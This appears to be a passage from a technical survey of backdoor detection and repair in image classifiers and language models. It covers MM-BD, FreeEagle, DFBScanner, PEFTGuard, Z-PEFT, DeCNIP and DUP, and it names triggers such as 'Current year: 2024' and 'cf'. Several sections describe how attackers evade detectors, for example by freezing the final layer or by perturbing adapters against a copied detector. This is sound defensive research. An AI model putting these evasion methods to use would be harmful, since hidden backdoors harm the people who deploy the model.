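A defender with no infected models can't measure the AUC either, so they wouldn't know whether their detector performs like the electricity detector or the film-review one.

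### Comparing the classes within one model

A detector that trains no models needs another reference for normal behaviour. If a backdoor has one target class, the model's other classes can show how an uninfected class behaves. Neural Cleanse uses this idea by comparing mask sizes across classes, but it needs clean pictures and assumes that the trigger is a mask and a pattern.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid both requirements. For each class c, their detector searches for the picture x that maximises

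g_c(x) − max g_k(x) over all k ≠ c,

where g_c(x) is the model's score for class c before conversion into probabilities. The result is the class's maximum margin. The search starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step to widen the margin. The researchers repeated it from 30 starting points and kept the largest result.

They expect the target class to have an unusually large margin because the trigger is the same, or nearly the same, in every poisoned picture, while ordinary birds or cars vary. The network therefore learns to respond to the trigger very strongly. They illustrate this with a linear model that classifies every training picture by a margin of at least τ. For a clean picture x of class s, and the same picture with a trigger v that sends it to class t,

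w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ and w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two gives w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ. The trigger has to cancel the original margin and then create a new one in the other direction. This is an intuition rather than a proof, because a deep network isn't linear.

To decide whether the largest margin r_max is an outlier, the detector fits a probability distribution H₀ to the margins of the other classes and calculates

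p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1),

where K is the number of classes. It flags the model if p is below 0.05. The exponent corrects for picking the largest of many values. If H₀(r_max) is 0.995, then p is 0.044 in a model with ten classes, so the detector flags it. With 200 classes, p is 0.63, because one margin that large is likely to occur by chance.

On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected between 77% and 100% of the infected models for each of ten kinds of attack, and identified the correct target class. Across four datasets, it flagged seven of 100 clean models, close to the 5% expected from its cut-off. The researchers also trained MNTD with its official code for CIFAR-10. It detected 83% of the BadNets models but at most 10% of those whose trigger altered a single pixel, and it flagged 27% of the clean models.

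MM-BD detected weaker backdoors less reliably. In a clean-label attack with 6% of the training data poisoned, it detected eight of ten models. At 1.5%, it detected only six, although the attack still succeeded 65% of the time. It was also less reliable on point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that clean point-cloud models have natural patterns that act like triggers. They also acknowledge that a training set with very uneven class sizes could cause false alarms.

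#### FreeEagle

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed *FreeEagle* for sites that host models, where uploaders often provide no data. The detector splits the network at a middle layer and examines only the later part. They argue that in an infected model this part must prioritise the trigger's features over ordinary ones, so it should have a slight bias toward the target class even when no trigger is present. The difference in the output probabilities might be between 0.00001 and 0.01.

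The detector works as follows:

1. For each class, generate a list of artificial activations that makes the later layers predict that class confidently. Do this twice and average the results.
2. Feed each averaged list to the later layers and record the probabilities of the other classes.
3. Calculate the average probability that each class receives from the other classes' lists.
4. Compare the largest average with the rest, using (largest − Q₃)/(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the quartiles.

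Suppose the ten averages, in units of 0.0001, are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 13. The quartiles are 2 and 4, so the result is (13 − 4)/(4 − 2) = 4.5.

An infected model can also give an unusually low result. Cats and dogs look alike, so in a clean CIFAR-10 model "cat" receives a fairly high average from the "dog" activations. A weak backdoor can raise a second class to about the same level, which makes the largest average stand out less. FreeEagle therefore subtracts a typical result for clean models, 1.0 for colour pictures and 1.5 for greyscale ones, and takes the absolute value of the difference. In the example, the final score is 3.5.

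FreeEagle examines each class separately, so it can look for backdoors that affect only some source classes. On traffic signs, it caught at least 99% of models whose backdoors affected every class and 76% to 89% of those whose backdoors affected only some. Its false alarm rate was between 3% and 5%. It was weaker on datasets with few classes, where quartiles are unreliable, and on infected models trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training pictures.

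An attacker can try to evade FreeEagle by confining the backdoor to the layers before the split. On traffic signs, this reduced the detection rate from 99% to 44%, but the attack then succeeded only about 5% of the time.

#### BARBIE

BARBIE, a detector from 2025, also examines the later layers. According to *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, it uses random noise and gradient searches, then calculates a "relative competition score" meant to measure how far a backdoor separates infected models from clean ones. BARBIE detects whether a model is infected but does not identify the target class.

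### Reading the final layer

DFBScanner, the detector that *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* proposes, runs no inputs through the model at all. It reads only the final layer, which turns the network's features f(x) into a score for each class, z_i = w_i·f(x) + b_i. Suppose a trigger changes the features by δ. For the target class t to beat every other class j by a margin Δ, the network needs

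(w_t − w_j)·f(x) + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ.

The ordinary features of a cat picture might put "cat" 4 points ahead of "airplane", the target. The trigger raises one feature by 2. If the airplane weight for that feature is 1 higher than the cat weight, the trigger narrows the gap by only 2 points and the network still predicts "cat". Training can increase the difference in weights to 3, so that the trigger shifts the gap by 6 points and the attack works. Training can also raise the airplane bias, but that favours "airplane" on clean pictures too.

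The gradients support the same conclusion. For a triggered picture labelled t, the gradient of the error is p_t − 1 for the bias b_t and (p_t − 1) f(x̂) for the weights w_t, where p_t is the network's probability for the target and f(x̂) is the vector of the triggered picture's features. Early in training p_t is small, so each poisoned picture pushes up the bias and the weights attached to its active features. Every class gets such pushes from its own pictures, but the target class gets extra ones from the poisoned pictures.

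The effect varies between networks. In some infected CIFAR-10 models, the target class had a clearly higher average weight. In a ResNet-18 with a blended backdoor, the target class's average weight looked ordinary, but its bias was the largest of any class. The researchers found an earlier detector, DQ, unreliable because it uses only average weights.

#### The indicators

DFBScanner calculates twelve basic quantities for each class:

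| Aspect | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the weights | Mean, absolute value of the mean, variance, standard deviation |
| Size of the weights | Average absolute weight, Euclidean length, share of total squared weight |
| Bias | Bias alone, bias plus the sum of the weights, rescaled bias plus rescaled mean weight |
| Direction and certainty | Average cosine distance from the other classes' weights, a certainty score based on the sum of the weights |

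It also expresses each quantity in four other ways that show how far a class is from the rest. One is the z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations. If nine classes have a mean weight of 0.010 and the tenth has 0.030, the average is 0.012 and the standard deviation is 0.006, so the tenth class has a z-score of 3. The twelve quantities and their variants make 60 indicators, and two more combine the mean weight with the bias, for a total of 62.

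A class's anomaly score is the average of the indicators in use. DFBScanner uses cosine similarity to compare a model's list of class scores with the average list for clean models. Suppose a four-class task has an average clean list of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Another clean model with (0.5, 0.45, 0.55, 0.5) has a similarity of 0.998, while an infected one with (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9) has 0.92. A threshold of 0.97 would separate them. When DFBScanner flags a model, it reports the class with the highest score as the target.

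The comparison with clean models lets DFBScanner account for classes that always look unusual in a given dataset. It also helps detect all-to-all attacks, which change every class and may leave no outlier. DFBScanner detected all 120 all-to-all models in its tests.

#### The main results

The researchers trained 5,124 infected models and 382 clean ones, using four datasets, twelve network designs and 20 kinds of trigger. In their headline result, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of infected models, flagged 0.95% of clean ones and took about 1 millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. Those percentages come from a smaller set of 1,200 infected and 210 clean models, so only two clean models were flagged. On the larger set of 4,320 single-target infected models and all 382 clean ones, DFBScanner caught 97.22% of the infected models and flagged 16 clean ones (4.19%).

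DFBScanner did worse than its averages on some models. On CIFAR-10, it caught 80% of the infected VGG16 models and 66% of those based on a small six-layer convolutional network. The researchers attribute this to the several fully connected layers at the end of these designs, which spread the change across more than one layer. When they varied the patch's size, position and colour, DFBScanner caught only eight of 32 infected models with the small design on CIFAR-10, while MM-BD caught 14.

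The method did better on backdoors that attackers insert by changing weights. It detected all 40 models infected by flipping individual bits in memory and all 64 infected by DFBA, the attack that uses one neuron per layer.

#### Evading DFBScanner

The inequality for the final layer also shows how to evade the detector. An attacker can leave that layer's weights and biases unchanged and instead make δ larger or change its direction, so that the layer assigns the features of triggered pictures to the target class.

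The researchers tested this by training a clean model, freezing its final layer and retraining the rest on poisoned data. DFBScanner then caught only 11.7% of the infected models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The attack success rate fell by 8 to 9 points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3, much smaller losses than evading FreeEagle required. A milder method, which penalises weights and biases that differ from those of other classes, reduced the detection rates to 65% and 57% respectively.

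An attacker who expects a recipient to use DFBScanner can therefore evade it with little effort. The researchers suggest inspecting earlier layers in such cases, but do not test this.

### The labelled models behind the settings

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* calls DFBScanner data-free because it needs no pictures to inspect a model. The researchers did need another 1,024 labelled models, 160 clean and 864 infected, to select the indicators, calculate the average clean list and set the similarity threshold. The most accurate version has separate settings for each of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, or about 57 labelled models per combination. Huster and colleagues, who don't claim to do without labelled models, generally needed about 50 for their linear classifier.

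The choice of indicators matters less than the rest of the method. With all 62 indicators and no selection, DFBScanner detected 95.9% of infected models in the smaller set and flagged 4.2% of clean ones. With a single selection of indicators for all networks and datasets, the figures were 96.3% and 2.9%.

The settings also transferred well to new attacks. When the researchers left a random half of the attacks out of the configuration models, the detection rate fell from 90.2% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.2% to 96.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, and did not change on traffic signs. Transfer to an unfamiliar task is less certain, because the main test used only combinations of network and dataset that were also in the configuration set. A clean list for ten classes can't be compared with a model that has 43. Someone with an unusual network would probably have to train new reference models, which requires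 data.

FreeEagle has a similar requirement, because the value it subtracts is a typical result for clean models, and someone must have measured some to get it. Fu and colleagues also used 30% of their labelled models to set its threshold, choosing the lowest value that flagged no more than 5% of the clean ones. That rule needs clean models but no infected ones. They set a separate threshold for each combination of dataset, network and attack. With one threshold for all of them, the detection rate was 65%, lower than in 25 of the 26 separate tests. A recipient doesn't know the attack, so 65% is the more realistic figure.

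MM-BD comes closest to needing nothing, because its 5% cut-off comes from statistics and not from other models. But the DFBScanner researchers found that this cut-off was no longer the best choice when they changed the network or dataset, so they adjusted it for each combination in their own comparison. They tested all four detectors on the 1,200 infected and 210 clean models:

| Detector | Models its settings rely on | Infected models caught | Clean models flagged | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, Tiny-ImageNet |
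|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | None as published, labelled ones here | 39% | 21% | 16 seconds | 30 minutes |
| FreeEagle | Clean | 38% | 12% | 75 seconds | 30 minutes |
| BARBIE | Clean, to set the normal range | 88% | 59% | 3 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| DFBScanner | Clean and infected | 97% | 1% | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |

BARBIE flagged most of the infected models but also more than half of the clean ones, which a recipient would then have discarded. Berta and colleagues' J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.29 for BARBIE, 0.26 for FreeEagle, 0.17 for MM-BD and 0.96 for DFBScanner. The three slower detectors run on a graphics card and search separately for each class, so they take much longer when there are 200 classes.

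These figures come from the winning detector's own developers, and they are far below the results originally reported for FreeEagle and MM-BD by their developers. The choice of models may explain part of the gap. The comparison covers more network designs than either original test, and six of its ten main attacks change the picture in complex ways instead of using a simple patch or blend. The researchers who ran the comparison suggest that BARBIE raised so many false alarms because their clean models, trained from different random starting weights, varied more than its normal range allowed.

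BARBIE also did badly in a test by another group. *Checkerboard* (2026), which proposes a clean-label attack, reports that BARBIE's official code caught 2% of 20 infected CIFAR-10 models, averaged over five runs, and flagged 7.3% of 200 clean ones.

### Using a pool of unlabelled models

A site that hosts many models for the same task may not need labels if most of the models are clean. DFBScanner tested this by adding one, two or three infected models to the clean models for each combination of network and dataset, which numbered about 21 on average. It calculated how similar each model's list of scores was to the others' and flagged the models whose average similarity was unusually low.

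| Infected models per combination | Infected models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 18 | 1 of 382 |
| 2 | 35 of 36 | 1 of 382 |
| 3 | 51 of 54 | 0 of 382 |

This test used no labels to set the clean reference and the threshold, but the paper doesn't specify whether the test used all 62 indicators or a selection made earlier with labelled models. The clean models in each group had the same design and training settings, whereas models that strangers upload would vary more. Someone who downloads a single model has no such group unless they can find other models of the same design for the same task.

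## Applying pruning and refusal to language models

Most of the defences described so far are for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A large language model instead generates text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style of writing. To reconstruct a trigger, a defender has to swap one token for another and observe the effect.

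Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger once per class, but the harmful output of a backdoored language model has no fixed class. The model might insult the user or answer a dangerous question in many wordings. Researchers usually have another model judge whether each answer is harmful, so the measured attack success rate depends partly on that judge.

Labelled models also become much harder to store and train. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so a collection as large as MNTD's 4,096 shadow models would take up about 57 terabytes. Few recipients could afford to train even one such model from scratch.

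### Adapters

People who customise a language model often leave its weights unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. In the most common type, LoRA, the adapter for a weight matrix W₀ consists of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer now calculates

y = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the adapter's rank. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, d and k are both 4,096, so W₀ has 16.8 million values. An adapter of rank 8 adds only 65,536 values.

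Users share adapters much as they share models. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Hugging Face website had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024. An attacker can publish an infected adapter that adds a backdoor to any clean model it is loaded into.

Adapters also make a labelled collection practical, because every example can use the same base model. Sun and colleagues mostly trained adapters of rank 256 for two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. At two bytes per value, 500 of these take up about 134 gigabytes, compared with 7 terabytes for 500 full copies of the model. They note that an attacker needs only a consumer graphics card to produce an infected adapter, and a defender can make labelled examples the same way.

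### The PEFTGuard collection and classifier

PEFTGuard is a meta-classifier that reads an adapter's weights. To train and test it, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters:

| What varies | Adapters |
|---|---|
| Task and attack, on Llama-2-7B | 4,000 |
| Which matrices the adapter changes | 2,500 |
| Type of adapter | 2,000 |
| Rank | 800 |
| Base language model | 3,000 |
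| Models that process pictures | 1,000 |

Most groups have 250 clean adapters and 250 infected ones, and the researchers used 80% of each group for training. They infected adapters by poisoning 5% of each one's training data.

The collection uses four attacks for film reviews and news stories. RIPPLES inserts a rare word such as "cf", and InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence. Syntactic rewrites the text with a particular sentence structure, while StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible. In other groups, the trigger makes the model produce toxic text. The collection includes weak backdoors, some of which rarely work, because even an occasional toxic answer can do harm.

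PEFTGuard first multiplies B by A, which gives a matrix of the same size whatever the adapter's rank. It does this for the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each attention layer, where each token draws information from the others. It then stacks the results from all L layers into a block of 2L × d × k numbers. For Llama-2-7B that is 64 × 4,096 × 4,096, or just over a billion. A convolutional layer shrinks the block, and fully connected layers then classify the adapter as clean or infected. The defender doesn't have to run the language model or supply any text.

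On Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard classified between 98.3% and 100% of test adapters correctly for each of 11 combinations of task and attack. It did equally well on six other base language models, with a separate classifier for each. Most of these tests used about 100 adapters, so a single mistake lowers the accuracy by about one percentage point.

Sun and colleagues also tested MNTD, using the activations in the language model's last layer as features. It reached 88% accuracy on a small model that classifies film reviews, but only 51% on Llama-2-7B adapters that follow instructions, half of which were infected. PEFTGuard scored 99% and 100% on the same two tasks.

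PEFTGuard needs far fewer labelled examples than MNTD's original tests used. Its accuracy on one instruction-following task was 97% with 100 training adapters, plus 40 for validation, and 100% with 200 training adapters.

### Transfer to unfamiliar adapters

These results come from classifiers trained on the same attack they were tested on. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one of the four text attacks and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was a classifier trained on Syntactic and tested on StyleBkd, which reached 95%.

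The AUC scores were better, ranging from 66% to 99%. A classifier trained on StyleBkd, for example, had an AUC of 85% on Syntactic but an accuracy of only 50%. It tended to score infected adapters higher than clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A recipient can't easily correct the threshold without labelled examples of the new attack.

Training on more kinds of attack helped. The researchers trained three classifiers on three of the attacks, using a method that groups adapters with the same label, and averaged the classifiers' weights. Accuracy on the fourth attack was between 90% and 95%. On the Syntactic attack, accuracy was 68% with grouping alone, 74% with averaging alone and 91% with both.

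PEFTGuard also transferred well between most types of adapter. A classifier trained on LoRA was at least 99% accurate on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA. On AdaLoRA, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0%, which means that it scored every infected adapter below every clean one. The weights did differ, but in the opposite direction, and a recipient without labelled AdaLoRA adapters couldn't know that. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA was 100% accurate on it. Sun and colleagues suggest that transfer failed because AdaLoRA adjusts the rank during training. Differences in LoRA's rank mattered little. A classifier trained on rank 256 was at least 96% accurate on ranks from 8 to 2,048.

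Transfer to another base model is harder. A model with more layers or larger matrices produces an input of a different size, so the defender has to train a new classifier on new adapters. Sun and colleagues say they shrank the inputs from several models to a common size and still detected backdoors well, but they give no figures and leave transfer to unknown models for future work. PEFTGuard also examines only the adapter, so it can't detect a backdoor in the base model's weights.

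### Evading PEFTGuard

Because PADBench is public, an attacker can train a copy of the detector and adjust an adapter's weights until the copy judges it clean. Sun and colleagues tested this on infected film-review adapters, assuming that the attacker knew the detector's training data and settings. Adding random noise never fooled PEFTGuard. Small repeated changes, each chosen to lower the copy's suspicion, worked better:

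| Size of the changes | Adapters that fooled PEFTGuard | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Small | 16% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Medium | 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| Large | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |

In this test, evading the detector weakened the backdoor but hardly changed clean accuracy, although the researchers conclude that evasion significantly degrades the model. With medium changes, attack success varied widely between adapters, so an attacker could make several and publish one that fools the detector and has a working backdoor.

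### Spectral analysis of the weights

A classifier that reads a billion raw weights can learn details that occur in only one attack. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Z-PEFT* by giving the classifier a short summary of each adapter based on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They expect a backdoor to make a strong, specific change to the model, which would leave a different pattern of singular values from ordinary training.

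Two of the measures they use are

concentration = σ₁ / Σσᵢ and stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. A matrix with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.8 and a stable rank of 1.03, so nearly all of its effect lies in one direction. With values of 4, 3 and 3, the concentration is 0.4 and the stable rank is 2.1.

Each attention layer in Llama-2-7B has 32 parallel parts called heads. Z-PEFT divides the adapter's changes by head and calculates 16 numbers for each one, the eight largest singular values and eight summaries of the whole set. It does this for the query matrix, the value matrix and their sum. That makes 49,152 numbers per adapter, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter.

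Z-PEFT needs no text and doesn't run the language model, but it does need training on labelled adapters, which Pitzalis and colleagues took from PADBench. They call it "zero-shot" because they test it on attacks that were absent from the training set. The table shows AUC scores on news adapters, averaged over classifiers that were each trained on one of the other three attacks:

| Attack in the test | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard |
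|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 88% | 74% |
| RIPPLES | 86% | 82% |
| Syntactic | 81% | 82% |
| StyleBkd | 94% | 87% |

Z-PEFT did better in eight of the 12 individual combinations. Its worst score was 60%, when it was trained on RIPPLES and tested on Syntactic. The PEFTGuard figures are for the plain version, without the grouping and averaging that improved its transfer.

An even shorter summary did badly in the same comparison. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices. They report 100% accuracy on test adapters they made for three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. When Pitzalis and colleagues tested the method on RIPPLES, Syntactic and StyleBkd, its AUC was between 37% and 64%, and it was no higher when the training and test attacks were the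 same. PADBench's news adapters change only two of the four matrices, which may explain some of the difference.

Some methods need no labelled models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights that can reveal one of the words or word parts in the trigger. An attacker can defeat this method by not training the layers it scans and filling them with random noise. This reduced the method's successes to 0 of 16, while the backdoor still worked every time in the eight models whose layers were filled with noise. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) instead subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect's and looks for concentrated differences. This requires a trusted copy of the original model, and according to the paper, its measurements don't establish how accurate detection is in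 general.

### Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, an option for recipients who would rather repair a language model. It targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Like Neural Cleanse, but unlike adversarial neuron pruning, it needs a working trigger before it can choose which neurons to prune.

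Li and colleagues noticed that a trigger makes the model's internal activations on a harmful request resemble those on an ordinary one. They therefore search for a trigger m that minimises

Σ CrossEntropy(f(m ⊕ x), f(y)),

where x is a harmful request, y is an ordinary one, f gives the model's output probabilities and ⊕ places the trigger in front of the request. The defender proceeds as follows:

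1. Put three exclamation marks in front of each harmful request.
2. Use gradients to find tokens that would lower the sum, try a batch of random replacements and keep the best.
3. Save the result as a trigger if it produces harmful answers often enough, and repeat the search to find others.
4. Measure each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the triggers, A_trig. Do the same for ordinary requests and for harmful ones without triggers, and call the midpoint of those two averages A_normal.
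5. Select the neurons whose activation changes most and multiply their weights by 0.1.

A neuron qualifies if both averages are positive and A_trig exceeds A_normal by more than both η and λ × A_normal. In two of the three weight matrices in each feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, a neuron also qualifies if its activation changes sign and moves by more than η. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers used η = 1 and λ = 0.25. A neuron that rises from 4 to 5.5 qualifies, as does one in those two matrices that moves from −0.5 to 0.8. One that rises from 10 to 11.5 doesn't, because the increase is 15%, below the required 25%. On average, DeCNIP selects about 0.1% of the neurons.

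#### Why it doesn't set neurons to zero

DeCNIP weakens the selected neurons instead of removing them, so it isn't pruning in the strict sense. Li and colleagues varied the multiplier on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many programming problems the model solved at the first attempt:

| Multiplier | Attack success | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% |
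| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% |
| 1 (no repair) | 86.5% | 48.9% |

Setting the neurons to zero removed the backdoor but destroyed almost all of the model's ability to program, so these few neurons must also matter for ordinary work. The paper's list of settings gives the multiplier as 0.01, but the text and the other results use 0.1, which is the value to copy.

#### The data it needs

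DeCNIP needs 50 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. It does not need the original training data or any labelled models, but the defender needs a way to judge whether an answer is harmful.

The defender in these experiments had help that a recipient wouldn't have. The researchers accepted a trigger if its success rate was at least 90% of the real trigger's, but a recipient can't measure the real trigger's success rate. They also took the 50 harmful requests from a collection they had used to plant at least two of the backdoors.

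The search usually finds strings of code and word fragments, such as "import Biblioth initialize", that are unrelated to the real trigger but work almost as often. But the search is based on GCG, a method for finding text that makes ordinary models answer harmful requests, and Li and colleagues don't report running the search on clean models. Finding such a string is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor and doesn't justify refusing a model.

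#### Fine-tuned and edited backdoors

The researchers planted two backdoors by fine-tuning and two by editing weights directly. They tested the repaired models with the real triggers on 712 harmful requests from other collections. The table shows attack success rates averaged over five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Safety fine-tuning, one of seven rival defences tested, trains the model further on examples of safe answers.

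| Attack | Method | Trigger | No repair | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Fine-tuning | "Discussing OpenAI" | 73.4% | 24.9% | 3.8% |
| SleeperAgent | Fine-tuning | "Current year: 2024" | 74.9% | 26.9% | 1.6% |
| BadEdit | Editing | "BadMagic" | 68.9% | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| JailbreakEdit | Editing | "cf" | 43.5% | 14.2% | 3.3% |

DeCNIP worked about equally well on both kinds of backdoor. It also weakened the real triggers, so the strings it found must act through some of the same neurons as those triggers. It did worst on Llama-2-7B, where VPI and JailbreakEdit still succeeded about 16% of the time. Safety fine-tuning reduced average attack success rates to at most 3.1% on three of the models, but left them above 50% on the two Llama models.

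None of the four attackers tried to evade DeCNIP, and all the backdoors were meant to unlock harmful answers. The search would probably miss a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code or subtly promotes a product, because the model's answers to harmful requests might not change.

#### The effect on ordinary ability

Li and colleagues compared each repaired model with the infected model it came from. The conversation scores below come from MT-Bench, where another language model rates answers out of 10, and the programming scores come from HumanEval. Each pair of scores gives the average before and after repair.

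| Model | Conversation | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.4 / 6.2 | 11.3% / 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9 / 7.2 | 49.0% / 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.3 / 8.1 | 45.9% / 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 / 7.7 | 74.8% / 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3 / 7.1 | 80.8% / 79.2% |

Programming ability fell by less than 3 points on every model. Conversation scores fell slightly more on Llama-3.1-8B, where the largest drop for a single attack was from 7.9 to 7.0. By comparison, safety fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's programming score to 0.4%.

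Sometimes the attack itself damages the model. JailbreakEdit left Gemma-2-9B able to solve only 1% of the programming problems, compared with about 60% for the other infected Gemma models. A recipient who tested that model on programming would have good reason to reject it without looking for a backdoor.

### Unlearning instead of pruning

A recipient can also train a backdoor out of a language model. *DUP*, a method that Hu, Ding and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, first screens users' inputs for triggers. Its detector measures how far an input's activations are from those of clean inputs, and whether the activations change mostly in one direction from layer to layer. On average, it missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones.

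The defender then trains a LoRA adapter to remove the backdoor, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The training minimises

−λ₁ KL(new ‖ old) + λ₂ CrossEntropy(new, correct label).

The first term uses the flagged inputs and rewards the repaired model for answering them differently from the infected one. The second uses clean, labelled examples to preserve accuracy. Without the second term, the repair removed the backdoor but made the model useless.

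Hu and colleagues tested the repair against four attacks on four models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The attack success rate was at most 5.8% after repair, and below 1.5% on the two largest models. Clean accuracy was between 83.5% and 92.0%, but they don't report the accuracy before repair in the main comparison, so the repair's effect on accuracy is unclear. In a separate test on BERT, the smallest model family in the study, they trained the backdoors to make triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network. The highest success rate after repair then rose to 12.3%.

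DUP needs triggered inputs, so it can help only after someone has used the trigger, whereas DeCNIP can repair a model before anyone uses it. The tests of DUP covered only classification, where every answer has a known correct label. Neither paper compares the two methods.

Someone with a clean copy of the base model can use a simpler option, fine-mixing, which blends the infected weights with the clean ones and then fine-tunes the result. Sun and colleagues tried it on a film-review model with 5,000 clean reviews. Attack success fell from 100% to 7.2%, while accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. Plain fine-tuning left attack success at 9.8% and accuracy at 93.9%.

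### The size of the models tested

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small language models. The largest model had 3 billion weights in the DUP tests and 13 billion in PADBench, and the main Z-PEFT experiments used a model with 7 billion. Li and colleagues also tried DeCNIP on Llama-2-70B, where it reduced average attack success from 56.5% to 7.3%. They don't mention the effect on ordinary ability when discussing that test.

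GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020. Kimi K2, a model released in 2025 that anyone can download, has about a trillion. That is roughly 14 times as many as the largest model in the DeCNIP tests and 77 times as many as the largest in PADBench. Companies that keep their models on their own servers often don't publish the models' sizes.

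## Deciding whether to accept a model and checking a repair

The probability that a flagged model is infected depends on both the detector's error rates and how common infected models are among those the recipient tests.

### Infection rates

Suppose a model-sharing site uses DFBScanner to test 10,000 models, of which 100 are infected. In its main test, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of infected models and flagged 0.95% of clean ones. At those rates, the site would refuse about 97 infected models (100 × 0.9717) and 94 clean ones (9,900 × 0.0095), so only 51% of its refusals would be correct. If half of the 10,000 models were infected, the site would refuse about 4,859 infected models and 48 clean ones, and 99% of its refusals would be correct.

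In general, the share of refusals that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of models that are infected, t the share of infected models that the detector catches, and f the share of clean models that it flags. The last column of the next table uses the rates that *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* reports for its larger set of models, 97.22% and 4.19%.

| Infected models in 10,000 | Infected models refused | Clean models refused | Correct refusals | Correct refusals, larger set's rates |
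|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 95 | 9% | 2% |
| 100 | 97 | 94 | 51% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 972 | 86 | 92% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 4,859 | 48 | 99% | 96% |

When infected models are rare, the share of refusals that are correct depends mainly on the false-alarm rate f, which researchers often measure on few clean models. The 0.95% comes from two false alarms among 210 clean models, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.4%. With 100 infected models in 10,000, between 22% and 90% of refusals could therefore be correct.

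The false-positive rate also varies by task. In the larger set, DFBScanner flagged 7.14% of clean CIFAR-10 models but only 0.67% of clean traffic-sign models. If 1% of models were infected, about 11% of the refused CIFAR-10 models would actually be infected, compared with about 60% of the refused traffic-sign models.

A pass is more informative. In the original example, about three infected models remain among the 9,809 that pass, so a pass lowers the chance of infection from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,500. This holds only if the attackers use backdoors like those in the test. If every attacker freezes the final layer, which cut DFBScanner's detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 11.7%, a model that passes still has a 0.9% chance of being infected.

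Xu and colleagues suggest that model stores could use MNTD to vet their models, but they report AUC, which can't go directly into the formula. If the detector's scores for clean and infected models follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 97% means that a threshold that flags 1% of clean models catches about 63% of infected ones. If 1% of all models were infected, only 39% of the refused models would be infected.

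### Weighing a wrongful refusal against a missed backdoor

A wrongful refusal costs the recipient a good model and the effort of finding or training another. The cost of a missed backdoor depends on what the model does, and is much higher for a road-sign classifier in a car than for a program that sorts holiday photographs. If a wrongful refusal costs R and a missed backdoor costs M, refusing is cheaper on average when the model's chance of being infected is above

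R / (R + M).

If missing a backdoor is 100 times as bad as refusing a clean model, the recipient should accept a model only when its chance of having a backdoor is below about 1%. In the example, the recipient should then refuse a flagged model, even though it has a 49% chance of being clean, and accept one that passes. If missing a backdoor is 10,000 times as bad, the limit is 0.01%, and even a model that passes is too risky to accept without further checks.

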